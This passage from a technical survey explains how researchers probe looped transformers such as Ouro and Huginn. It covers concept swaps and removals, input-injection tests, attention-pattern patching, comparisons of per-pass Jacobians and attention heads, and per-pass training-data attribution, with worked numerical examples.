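Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. According to the average map, moving the state along d raises the token's score at the target faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. Writing the concept with strength α adds this direction to the state, and removing it subtracts the part of the state that lies along it:

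writing: h ← h + αd

removing: h ← h − (h · d)d

If h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), writing with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4) and removing gives (0, 4). A swap moves the component along one concept's direction, d₁, to another's, d₂. Wang and Reid describe the swap in words, but its simplest form would be

h ← h + (h · d₁)(d₂ − d₁)

With d₂ = (0, 1), the same state becomes (0, 7).

Attention allows a different kind of change. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, computes z = AV. The pattern A contains the weights that determine which positions the head reads, and V contains the values it finds there. To patch the pattern, an experimenter combines the weights from run 1 with the values from run 2:

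z = A₁V₂

This changes which positions the head attends to, but not the information stored there. Replacing the whole output with A₁V₁ would also copy over run 1's information.

### Swapping a concept in Ouro

Wang and Reid used swaps on questions whose answers depend on a particular concept. If a question asks for the capital of France, for instance, swapping France for China should change the answer from Paris to Beijing. They made 192 such swaps, divided equally between countries, months, animals and numbers. Each swap acted on the middle layers of the chosen passes and at every token position. None of the number swaps worked, and the other results were:

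| Passes altered in Ouro 2.6B | Answers changed as predicted | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 21% | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 only | 29% | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| 4 only | 25% | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 7% | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Without intervention, Ouro answered 42 of 64 questions correctly (66 percent). A swap is unlikely to succeed on a type of question the model can't answer, so 66 percent is a fairer ceiling for the swap success rate than 100 percent. The untied Qwen3.6-27B changed its answer in 42 percent of trials.

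To see why single-pass swaps failed, Wang and Reid used the logit lens to record the ranks of both answers at the end of each pass. In unaltered runs, the original answer had a median rank of 1 by the end of pass 2. When a swap on pass 2 alone failed, the new answer first rose to a median rank of 7, but later passes undid the swap's effect. By the end of pass 4, the new answer had fallen to 44 and the original had returned to rank 1.

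Swaps on pass 4 alone failed for a different reason, since no later pass could undo them. They came too late to displace the original answer, which was already at rank 1 when pass 4 began. In the failed trials, the swap raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. When swaps on all three passes succeeded, they pushed the original answer down to a median rank of 294.

A swap on pass 3 gives 29 percent, higher than the 21 percent for pass 2 and the 25 percent for pass 4, although Wang and Reid describe it as falling between the two extremes. They expect a swap on pass 3 to have some of both problems, and the result can still fit this explanation if both are milder in the middle of the run. But the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (15–27 percent for pass 2, 23–36 for pass 3 and 19–31 for pass 4), so the order may be due to chance.

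The conclusion that a swap must cover every remaining pass is also too general. For countries, altering pass 2 alone worked almost as often as altering all three passes. The change must therefore have crossed two loop boundaries in some form, even though the average lens map lost Italy at one. The evidence that later passes repair an altered state comes from months and animals. Why countries differ is unclear. Their directions are further apart than those for months, which should make them easier to swap cleanly, but this doesn't readily explain why they differ from animals, whose directions are almost as far apart.

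### Removing one direction or ten

Removal gave a sharper result. For questions that each model had answered correctly, Wang and Reid removed the direction of the concept the question was about. In a wider version, they removed ten directions at once. For each state, they chose the ten token directions that best reconstructed it, turned them into perpendicular vectors of length 1, and placed these in the columns of a matrix Q:

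h ← h − QQᵀh

The table gives the number of correct answers that stayed correct. "Early part" means pass 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last group of passes in Huginn. "Last part" means pass 4 in Ouro and the final group in Huginn.

| What they removed | Ouro 2.6B (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) | Qwen3.6-27B (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, everywhere tested | 30 | 17 | 26 |
| One direction, early part only | 42 | 28 | – |
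| One direction, last part only | 32 | 17 | – |
| An unrelated word's direction | 42 | 28 | 36 |
| Ten directions, everywhere tested | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Ten directions, early part only | 6 | 27 | – |
| Ten directions, last part only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ten random token directions | 37 | 26 | 35 |

Removing a single direction on Ouro's pass 2 had no effect, but removing ten directions in the same place left only 6 of 42 answers (14 percent) intact. The first test alone could have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that Ouro didn't use its middle layers on pass 2. Wang and Reid infer that the later passes can rebuild one missing concept from what remains, but not a larger part of the state.

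The random control is weaker than it looks because ten random directions probably account for very little of each state, while the ten chosen directions account for most of it. The collapse could therefore depend partly on how much of the state was removed. A stronger control would remove an equally large part of the state in directions unrelated to the question.

The base model's results also hold in the Thinking version of Ouro 2.6B. There, 97 percent of answers survived the removal of one direction on pass 2, and 11 percent survived the removal of ten. Swaps on pass 2, 3 or 4 alone changed 17, 28 and 26 percent of answers, respectively, and swaps on all three passes changed 35 percent.

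### Only the last window matters in Huginn

Since Huginn's lenses reach back only about two passes, Wang and Reid divided its loop into windows, each leading up to one lens target. Swapping concepts in the last three windows changed 25 of 192 answers (13 percent). Swapping in the last window alone also changed 25, with identical counts in every category, while swapping in the second-to-last window alone changed only 5. Without intervention, Huginn answered 28 of 64 questions correctly (44 percent), so its poor result is partly due to the difficulty of the questions.

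Wang and Reid relate this to the range of the lenses, because a concept's direction is reliable only near the target of the lens that supplied it. But the second-to-last window has its own lens, with a target at pass 12, so its directions should have been reliable when the swap took place. A better explanation, supported by the tests of Huginn's input injection, is that the swap worked at first and the last four passes erased it.

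In another experiment, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model was about to name. The new concept appeared among Huginn's top five tokens in 124 of 126 cases, compared with 80 percent of cases in Ouro and 69 percent in Qwen. But when they wrote in a concept the model wasn't using and asked what it was thinking of, none of 97 concepts came near the top of Huginn's ranking, while Ouro ranked the written concept first in 31 percent of cases. As they increased the strength of "lightning," for example, its rank improved from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro, but only from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

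Wang and Reid attribute this difference to Ouro's training loss at every pass, but with only three models it could also come from something else that sets Ouro apart.

### Weakening and swapping the injected prompt

A concept can stay readable through all of Huginn's passes either because the loop's state stores it or because the core recomputes it each time from the encoded prompt, e. Suppose a one-number model updates its state by

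s′ = 0.25s + 0.75e

With e = 8, the state settles at 8 and stays there only because e is supplied again at every pass, although the constant value can look like a stored number. If e drops to 0, the state falls to 2, then 0.5, then 0.125 over the next three passes. If e changes to 4 instead, the state moves to 5, then 4.25, then 4.06.

Wang and Reid tested Huginn in both ways. They left the loop's state untouched and changed only the prompt encoding that enters the core with it. To weaken the injection from a chosen pass onwards, they multiplied e by a factor λ:

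sᵢ = R(λe, sᵢ₋₁)

At λ = 0.75, at least seven of eight prompts still produced their usual next token. At 0.25 or less, none did, even when the weakening began only four passes before the end. When the injection was cut off completely halfway through the run, the expected answer fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 on the first pass without it, and soon to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

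Weakening the injection may make the core fail because its input is unfamiliar, though, whatever the state has stored, since Huginn never received a prompt at a quarter of its normal strength in training. Swapping the injected prompt largely avoids this problem, because both encodings come from normal prompts. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, swapped them in both directions, and varied the pass on which the swap began. The final output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including those where the swap began with only four passes left. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

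The swap alone doesn't rule out storage, because new information could also overwrite a memory. Together, though, the tests make long-term storage unlikely, since the answer disappears when the prompt is removed and changes to match a new one. The state does seem to hold some information for about two passes. The tests also explain why changes in the second-to-last window have so little effect, since if four passes are enough to replace the whole answer, they are enough to erase a swapped concept.

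Input injection also coincides with greater stability. In tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo largely maintained the quality of their answers under random noise 50 times as large as the loop's starting state. Ouro and LoopUS produced broken or unrelated text under noise only four times as large as the starting state.

### Making a frozen core take one step or two

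If a pass depends so strongly on the state that enters it, changing that state might make the same weights perform a different operation. Wu and colleagues tested this with small models whose core has two layers. The task was like the cycle-following one, with ten nodes and a target eight links from the start, and training rewarded only the final answer.

Progress per pass varied, even between models that differed only in their random seed. Among twelve models trained with eight passes, some advanced one node per pass, while others advanced two nodes at a time and then stayed at the answer. One model trained with six passes mostly advanced two nodes on its second and third passes and one node on each of the last three.

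Wu and colleagues took this six-pass model, froze its weights and inserted a learned linear layer, J, before an additional seventh pass:

h₇ = F(J(h₆))

F is the frozen core, and h₆ is the state after the model has reached its answer. One version of J was trained to make the seventh pass move one node further, and another to make it move two. On new graphs, the model moved one node further in 48.2 percent of cases without J and in 99.6 percent with the one-step version. With the two-step version, it moved two nodes further in 98.2 percent of cases.

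The core, not J, has to combine the current node with a link listed elsewhere in the prompt. J has 25,088 trained parameters, but it acts on each token position separately, so it can't use information from other positions.

The core's training also limited what J could achieve. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair was trained only on the final answer, and the other was also trained on the correct node after every pass. With J, the models trained on every pass could take one step in 100 percent of cases but two steps in only 13.2 percent. The models trained only on the final answer could take one step in 66.5 percent of cases and two in 50.5 percent. This suggests that J mostly selects operations the core has already learned, although another kind of change to the state might achieve more.

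### Swapping attention patterns

To find out how J redirects the core, Wu and colleagues patched attention patterns and outputs from one run into another. Suppose run 1 is at node C and its prompt contains the link C → D, while run 2 is at node A and its prompt contains A → B and C → E. If run 2 receives run 1's attention pattern but keeps its own values, it should follow its own link from C and produce E. If it receives run 1's complete attention output, it should produce D. In three six-pass models, patching the pattern produced E in 77.8 percent of cases, and patching the output produced D in 80.9 percent.

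Wu and colleagues then swapped attention patterns between runs on the same graph that used different versions of J. Giving the one-step run the two-step run's patterns raised its share of two-step answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent. The reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent. Much of J's effect therefore comes from changing where attention reads, though the remaining failures suggest that other parts of the state matter too. They chose these three models because they showed both one-step and two-step progress, so the averages may not hold for other seeds.

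They also tested Ouro 2.6B on a text version, with ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" in shuffled order. Ouro had to name the person who held the letter after a given number of passes from hand to hand. They first fine-tuned it on questions with one to four steps, then froze it and trained a linear layer on questions with one to eight. The layer acted before the second, third and fourth passes of the loop. These are the results on 256 questions with eight steps:

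| Condition | Correct answers (of 256) |
|---|---|
| No linear layer | 0 |
| Linear layer | 251 |
| Attention patterns copied from the run with the layer to the run without it | 248 |
| Attention patterns copied the other way | 0 |
| Values copied instead of patterns | 0 |
| Patterns from an unrelated graph | 0 |
| Patterns from other heads | 0 |

The copied patterns came from 16 attention heads on the fourth pass. This is strong evidence that the answer reaches the output through those heads, but not that the patterns carry out the eight steps. The run with the linear layer may already have found the right sentence by the fourth pass. Copying its pattern would then only direct the other run's attention to the name in that sentence. The result also comes from a version of Ouro trained for this task, and the released model may handle such questions differently.

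J controlled the small models less reliably when Wu and colleagues applied it repeatedly. Applying the one-step version twice moved the model to the correct node in 93.6 percent of cases, but a third application reduced this to 56.3 percent. After eight applications, accuracy was about 10 percent, which is chance level for ten nodes. The order of the moves also mattered. A one-step move followed by a two-step move succeeded in 65.3 percent of cases, and the reverse order succeeded in 74.5 percent. In three of the other four models they tested, two successive one-step moves succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

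Training J for repeated use only delayed the decline. In separate eight-node models, a layer trained to continue the walk up to pass 16 was correct 97.4 percent of the time on passes 9 to 16, but 35.1 percent of the time on passes 17 to 32.

### Unnatural states and hidden repairs

One likely reason for the decline is that each altered pass leaves a state slightly unlike those on which J was trained. All interventions carry this risk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with states that lie inside a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle, and so never occurs naturally. The paper also reports such shifts in real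 networks with several common intervention methods.

A shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. But it can mislead researchers if it activates a route through the network that ordinary inputs don't use, because the output may still match their prediction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds such routes to models, without changing their behaviour on ordinary test prompts, to test whether detection methods can identify the interventions that activate them.

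An alteration can quickly become too strong. When Wang and Reid doubled the strength of their swaps, the number that succeeded fell from 73 to 14 in Ouro and from 25 to 2 in Huginn. Zhou and colleagues instead copied a complete vector from another run, which is safer because the vector itself occurs naturally, although its combination with the surrounding states may not.

Later layers can also repair changes in ordinary language models, which aren't looped. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer in such a model, another partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same in many later layers of different models, but the compensation was incomplete and varied between attention heads. Some of this compensation may require no new computation. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*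 (2026), earlier work traced part of it to normalisation. Removing a direction shortens the state, and normalisation then enlarges what remains, including other evidence for the original answer.

Wang and Reid altered Qwen's middle layers only as a single block, so they can't tell whether an untied network would also repair a change made only in an early part of that block. Without this comparison, it's unclear how much of Ouro's recovery comes from running the same layers again.

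If changing the state at one pass does not affect the answer, the model may not have used the altered information. Alternatively, later passes may have restored it, the removed direction may have been too narrow, or another part of the state may have held a copy. Recording the answer's rank immediately after the change helps to separate these cases. If the rank moves and then returns, later passes have undone the change. If it never moves, a sensible next test is to remove more directions at the same pass, and then to continue the removal through all the remaining passes.

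## How far a looped model behaves like an ordinary deep network

We can describe a looped model as a deep network that reuses its weights, or as one procedure run repeatedly. Both descriptions are true. Huginn with 16 passes performs the same operations as a stack of 68 layers, and its program runs the same four core layers 16 times. It is still unclear which description better predicts what a particular virtual layer does.

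Layer 26 of the larger Ouro model, for example, runs four times. If a layer's role depends on its position in the unrolled stack, the first run should resemble the neighboring virtual layers more than it resembles the third run, 96 virtual layers later. If the model instead repeats one procedure, all four runs should do much the same job, each within its own pass.

### Two ways to compare the maps

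Wang and Reid tested both predictions with the average Jacobian maps from their lenses. They first compared the maps that run from Ouro's virtual layers to the final state. Neighbouring maps had a cosine similarity of 0.989. Similarity fell to 0.804 for maps that start 48 virtual layers apart and to 0.087 for those 190 apart. It did not rise at multiples of 48, where both maps start from the same stored layer. Pairs from the same stored layer averaged 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs.

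The smooth decline is stronger evidence than these two averages. Pairs from the same stored layer are 48, 96 or 144 virtual layers apart, with an average of 80, compared with about 64 for all pairs. Same-layer pairs would therefore score slightly lower even if sharing weights made no difference.

Wang and Reid then measured each map to the end of its own pass, and the repetition became visible:

| Maps compared | Ouro 2.6B | Huginn |
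|---|---|---|
| Same position relative to their targets | 0.885 | 0.9991 |
| Different positions relative to their targets | 0.716 | 0.43 |
| Random pairs | 0.555 | – |

The Huginn figure of 0.9991 comes from two separately fitted lenses, one aimed at the end of pass 8 and the other at the end of pass 12. The 0.43 figure comes from shifting one of them by one pass, which pairs the same stored layers at different distances from their targets.

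A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a core has two layers that act on a pair of numbers. The first layer swaps the numbers and the second doubles them. The map from the state between the two layers to the end of the same pass doubles each number. The map from that state to the end of the next pass doubles the numbers, swaps them and doubles them again, so each number ends up four times as large and in the other's place. These two maps have a cosine similarity of 0, although both use the same two layers. If we instead measure each pass only to its own end, the map is the same doubling every time, and the similarity between passes is 1.

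Wang and Reid conclude that each description holds in its own frame of reference. The example suggests a slightly different reading, in which the first comparison shows that a layer's effect on the answer depends on how much of the procedure remains. That comparison is not evidence against repetition, because a model that only repeats one procedure can also have dissimilar maps to the final output.

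The second comparison has a weakness too, since maps from successive passes agree near a fixed point however the model got there. Zhang and colleagues found close agreement between the Jacobians of successive passes (0.85 to 0.99) in all 64 small looped models they trained. Every model solved problems of the trained length, but success on longer problems ranged from none to all and had no clear relation to the agreement. Ouro's maps fit the same pattern, agreeing most closely between passes 3 and 4 (0.988), when most predictions have stopped changing.

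It would also help to compare maps that cover the same number of layers but start at different ones, such as layers 10 to 20 and layers 30 to 40 of the same pass. Even these might look fairly similar, because residual connections carry much of the state forward unchanged. Wang and Reid's baselines also change the distance to the target. This explanation is more plausible for Ouro, where the gap is smaller (0.885 versus 0.716), than for Huginn (0.9991 versus 0.43).

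The repetition saves work because a lens fitted at one pass can be reused at the others. For Huginn at 16 passes, storing one pass's four maps takes about 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, compared with 3.6 gigabytes for all 64 maps in the core, and fitting takes correspondingly less time. In Ouro, a reused lens is only an approximation. In Huginn, it needs a separate check on the first few passes, because neither of the two lenses that agreed closely targeted those passes.

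The states show a similar pattern. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) describes looped models in which each layer can draw on the stored outputs of earlier passes. The outputs of one group of layers on different passes were far more alike than the outputs of different groups. With three passes, the weights the model gave to the stored outputs differed clearly between the two groups of layers but hardly at all between passes.

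### Stages of processing

In ordinary transformers, layers at different depths tend to do different work. Blayney and colleagues, following earlier research, distinguish three stages. The early layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers produce the states most useful to a probe answering questions about the text, and the last layers refine the next-token prediction. A looped model could go through these stages once across its whole unrolled stack or repeat them on every pass through the loop.

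To follow the first stage, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. Their mixing score for one attention pattern is

mixing score = 1/(T − 1) · Σ H(Aᵢ) / log i, summed over i = 2, …, T

Here T is the number of tokens, and Aᵢ is the set of attention weights from token i to itself and earlier tokens. H is the entropy of those weights, −Σ a log a, which is larger when attention is spread more evenly. For example, token 4 can attend to four tokens. If it gives each a weight of 1/4, its term is log 4 / log 4 = 1. If it splits its attention equally between two, the term is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, and if it attends to only one, the term is 0. Dividing by log i makes early and late tokens comparable, since early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to.

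In most of the models, the score rose and fell in the same way on every pass. Blayney and colleagues then compared each pass with the full depth of an ordinary model, adding the prelude and coda layers to each looped profile where a model has them. The correlations below are averages over passes:

| Looped model | Ordinary model | Correlation | Layers in the profile that loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | 6 of 14 |
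| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 | 6 of 18 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 | 24 of 24 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 | 4 of 8 |

The two highest correlations are less impressive than they look. More than half of the layers in those profiles run only once, so they contribute the same values to every pass and could match the ordinary model whatever the looped layers compute. The retrofitted Llama also began as Llama 3.2, so it may have kept the stages it already had. Ouro's 0.47 is more informative, because all of its layers loop and its developers trained it from scratch. Its correlation was 0.64 on the first pass.

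Ouro 2.6B began with two copies of the smaller model's layers, and each half of its stack still resembles the full depth of an ordinary Llama. A four-pass run therefore goes through the stages about eight times.

The later stages also repeat. Within a pass, probes on multiple-choice science questions generally did best in the middle layers, while logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. On Ouro's later passes, logit-lens accuracy first fell and then recovered, as we would expect if each pass converts its input out of a token-like form and back.

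The passes repeat the same stages but don't all achieve the same thing. In Huginn, probe accuracy climbed steeply over about the first ten passes before levelling off. Later passes worked on better states than earlier ones, much as the later layers of a deep network do.

### Why Huginn looks different

Huginn's mixing profile is unlike that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues examined, and they attribute this to Huginn's normalisation. In many transformers, a few numbers in the hidden state grow extremely large, and earlier research linked these massive activations to the changes in attention between stages. Huginn repeatedly normalises the running sum, which keeps these values from building up.

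They tested the explanation on the retrofitted Llama, where the second layer's MLP produces the massive activations. Setting that MLP's output to zero removed the resemblance to an ordinary model. This supports their explanation, although removing an MLP also removes whatever else it computes. A cleaner test would be to train two Huginn-style models that differ only in whether the running sum is normalised. Huginn's profile also has only eight points, so we can conclude little from a correlation of −0.24 except that there is no match.

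Huginn's maps nevertheless repeat more exactly from pass to pass than Ouro's, so a model's maps can repeat even when no single pass resembles an ordinary network.

Repetition can also break down when a model runs for more passes than it did in training. Ouro's stages drifted away from their usual pattern when it ran far beyond its four training passes, while those of the retrofitted Llama stayed the same. But stages can remain steady even while the state keeps moving. Blayney and colleagues picked the maths problem on which Huginn's states orbited most widely, and found that the model's attention profile barely changed over the last 64 of 128 passes.

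### Attention heads keep their roles

A mixing score averages over all the heads in a layer, so it could stay constant even if individual heads swapped functions between passes. One head might attend to the previous token on pass 1 and to a distant fact on pass 3. Earlier work had found such switching in looped vision transformers, and Olszowiec and colleagues looked for it in their eight language models.

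They described each head on each pass with eight statistics, including how much attention it gives to the current, previous and first tokens, how far back it attends and how widely it spreads its attention. They then divided the distance a head's statistics moved between passes by the typical distance between two different heads. A ratio of 0 means the head never changes, and a ratio near 1 means it changes about as much as two different heads typically differ.

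The ratio ranged from 0.02 in the retrofitted OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro 1.4B. In every model, heads kept their identities far better than when the researchers shuffled the labels. About half of the movement was common to all heads, and subtracting it reduced Ouro 1.4B's ratio to 0.24. Most of this common movement occurred between the first two passes, when attention to the first token rose from almost nothing to its final level. The rest was nearly the same for every prompt in Ouro and LoopUS, so it looks like a fixed adjustment for each pass.

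These results come only from the last layer of each core. The statistics are also coarse. They overlap so much that they amount to about two independent measurements, and they don't record what information a head retrieves, so two heads that attend equally far back for different facts would look the same.

This helps reconcile stable roles with evidence that attention redirects the computation. When Wu and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads on Ouro's fourth pass with patterns from another prompt, the model read its answer from the newly selected sentence in 71 percent of cases. A head can consistently fetch a relevant sentence while the incoming state determines which one. "One procedure run repeatedly" should therefore mean that the same function is applied to changing states, so different passes can perform different steps.

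Stable roles may also depend on each pass receiving the same kind of input. *SpiralFormer* (2026) presents a looped model whose passes work at increasingly fine resolution. Its attention shifts systematically from pass to pass, especially in certain heads.

### One weight, several passes

The unrolled diagram shows a separate box for each run of a layer, but the runs share the same stored weights. We can edit the state at a single run, whereas editing a weight affects every run of that layer.

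Take the simplest loop with a weight, h = wx + b, and apply it twice with w = 3, x = 2 and b = 1:

h₁ = 3 × 2 + 1 = 7

h₂ = 3 × 7 + 1 = 22

We can find how h₂ responds to w by treating each pass as if it had its own copy of the weight. A small increase in the first copy raises h₁ by x = 2 times that amount, and the second pass multiplies this by 3, so h₂ rises by 6 times the increase. A small increase in the second copy raises h₂ by h₁ = 7 times that amount. Both copies are really the same weight, so the two effects add and the gradient is 6 + 7 = 13.

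For larger edits, the effects of changing each pass separately don't add up to the full effect. If w rises from 3 to 4, the result rises from 22 to 37, an increase of 15. Changing w only on the first pass adds 6, and changing it only on the second adds 7. The remaining 2 comes from the increase in w on the second pass multiplying the increase in the first pass's output. So even if we test every pass separately, we can't predict exactly what changing the stored weight will do by adding up the results.

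Setting an attention head's weights to zero in Ouro removes the head from all four passes. If the model then starts to get answers wrong, the result doesn't show which passes depended on it. Blocking the head's output at one virtual layer narrows this down, but later passes may repair the damage, as they did when Wang and Reid removed a single concept from pass 2. The two experiments test different things, so it's worth doing both.

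Training adds the gradients from each pass in the same way. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) derives this for a simplified attention layer, where the gradient equals that of a single pass plus a term for each later pass. These terms can conflict. If the gradient from pass 1 would raise a weight and the one from pass 2 would lower it by the same amount, the weight doesn't change, whereas an untied network could adjust two separate weights. Some passes may contribute no gradient. In Huginn, the error signal reached back at most eight passes, so the first 24 passes of a 32-pass run did not directly affect how the core's weights changed.

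### Splitting a training example's influence by pass

Because the gradient is a sum over passes, we can also divide up the influence of the training data. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, start from an existing method called TracIn. It estimates how much training on an example z helped with a test example z′:

influence(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · gₖ(z′)

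The sum runs over saved copies of the model from different points in training. For copy k, gₖ(z) and gₖ(z′) are the gradients of the loss on the two examples, and ηₖ is the learning rate. If the gradients point in similar directions, the score is positive, and a training step on z also lowers the loss on z′.

Kaissis and colleagues split the test example's gradient into one part for each pass, φ₁ to φᵣ, and score each part separately:

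influence on pass t = Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · φₖ,ₜ(z′)

The scores for all passes add up to the original score for the core's weights. If h₂ in the two-pass example is the loss on the test example, its gradient has parts 6 and 7. With a training gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the total influence is 0.01 × 2 × 13 = 0.26, of which 0.12 comes from the first pass and 0.14 from the second. Splitting the total can reveal effects that cancel in the sum, such as a training example that helps on early passes and does equal harm on late ones.

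The main obstacle is memory, because a full gradient has as many numbers as the core has weights, and the method needs one for every example and pass. Kaissis and colleagues compress each gradient during the backward pass, before the software assembles it in full. For a 135-million-parameter model with 32 passes, this replaced about 100 million numbers per pass with about 98,000. A graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory could then process 40 examples at a time instead of four. The compression introduced an average error of about 4 percent in the per-pass scores and 2 percent in the totals. For a batch of 40, the calculation took about 2.6 seconds longer per saved copy than running the model alone.

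Kaissis and colleagues first applied the method to a small model that determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using one pass per bit. On the input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four passes, and the hidden state cycled through four clusters. We would expect a four-pass cycle from a model that processes the bits in order, because the running answer for this input repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0. They then replaced the model's readout with a table that assigned an answer to each cluster. The table gave the right answer for all the held-out alternating strings and agreed with the model on about 93 percent of ordinary 40-bit test strings. The attribution scores helped them decide where to look, but the evidence for the cycle comes from the hidden states.

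On Sudoku, reducing the number of passes hurt performance most on puzzles with many blanks. The influence of the training data also faded more slowly over the 32 passes for these puzzles. The difficulty of the training puzzles had much less effect. On the hardest test puzzles, hard training examples had 25.3 percent of their influence in the second half of the loop, compared with 24.3 percent for easy ones.

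The third experiment used a 328-million-parameter chat model trained with an average of four passes. Kaissis and colleagues traced influence from GSM8K training problems to test problems and found it concentrated at the end of the loop. The last pass usually accounted for at least half of the influence, whether the model ran for 2 passes or 16. They suggest that the model internally counts its passes and can therefore detect the last ones.

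A simpler explanation is that each pass shrinks the effect of earlier changes, so the loop settles. For example, the loop h = 0.5h + 1 settles at 2. Once it has settled, the last pass contributes 2 to the gradient with respect to the weight (0.5), the pass before it contributes 1, the one before that 0.5, and so on. The last pass provides about half of the total of 4 no matter how many passes came before, because each pass halves the effect of earlier changes, and this happens without the loop counting its passes. The model's GSM8K score also stopped improving after four passes, as it would if the loop had settled. Training a probe to predict the pass number from the hidden state would directly test whether the model counts passes.

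The method has other limits. TracIn's scores are easiest to interpret for plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with optimisers that rescale the gradients. The chat model's training sent error signals back through only four passes, while the attribution used every pass, so the scores include some signals that never changed the weights. Kaissis and colleagues also did not retrain a model without its most influential examples to test whether the scores predict those examples' effects.

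### Choosing the right description

If the number of passes is fixed, methods that examine or change one virtual layer work just as they do in ordinary networks. These include exact gradients, activation patching and probes fitted separately at each virtual layer. A catalogue of attention heads made on one pass should be a good first guide to the other passes, at least in models like those Olszowiec and colleagues tested.

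Methods that compare passes, or that act on the stored weights, need extra controls:

| Method | Control to add |
|---|---|
| Comparing lens readouts between passes | keep the distance to the target equal |
| Measuring how similar two passes are | include passes before the state settles |
| Deleting a head or layer | delete it on every pass, then on each pass alone |
| Attributing influence to training data | split it by pass and check how fast gradients shrink |

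Treating a looped model as an ordinary stack of layers can't answer some questions. Studying a 16-pass stack layer by layer can't show whether a 17th pass would improve the answer, leave it unchanged or make it worse, or whether nearby states would end up at the same answer. For these questions it is better to treat the model as a dynamical system, a rule applied repeatedly, and to study its fixed points and how quickly disturbances grow or fade.

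How useful that view is depends on the number of passes. Huginn runs dozens of passes, which gives its states time to settle. The commercial models loop only two or three times, so it is probably better to start with methods for ordinary deep networks, with controls for each pass.
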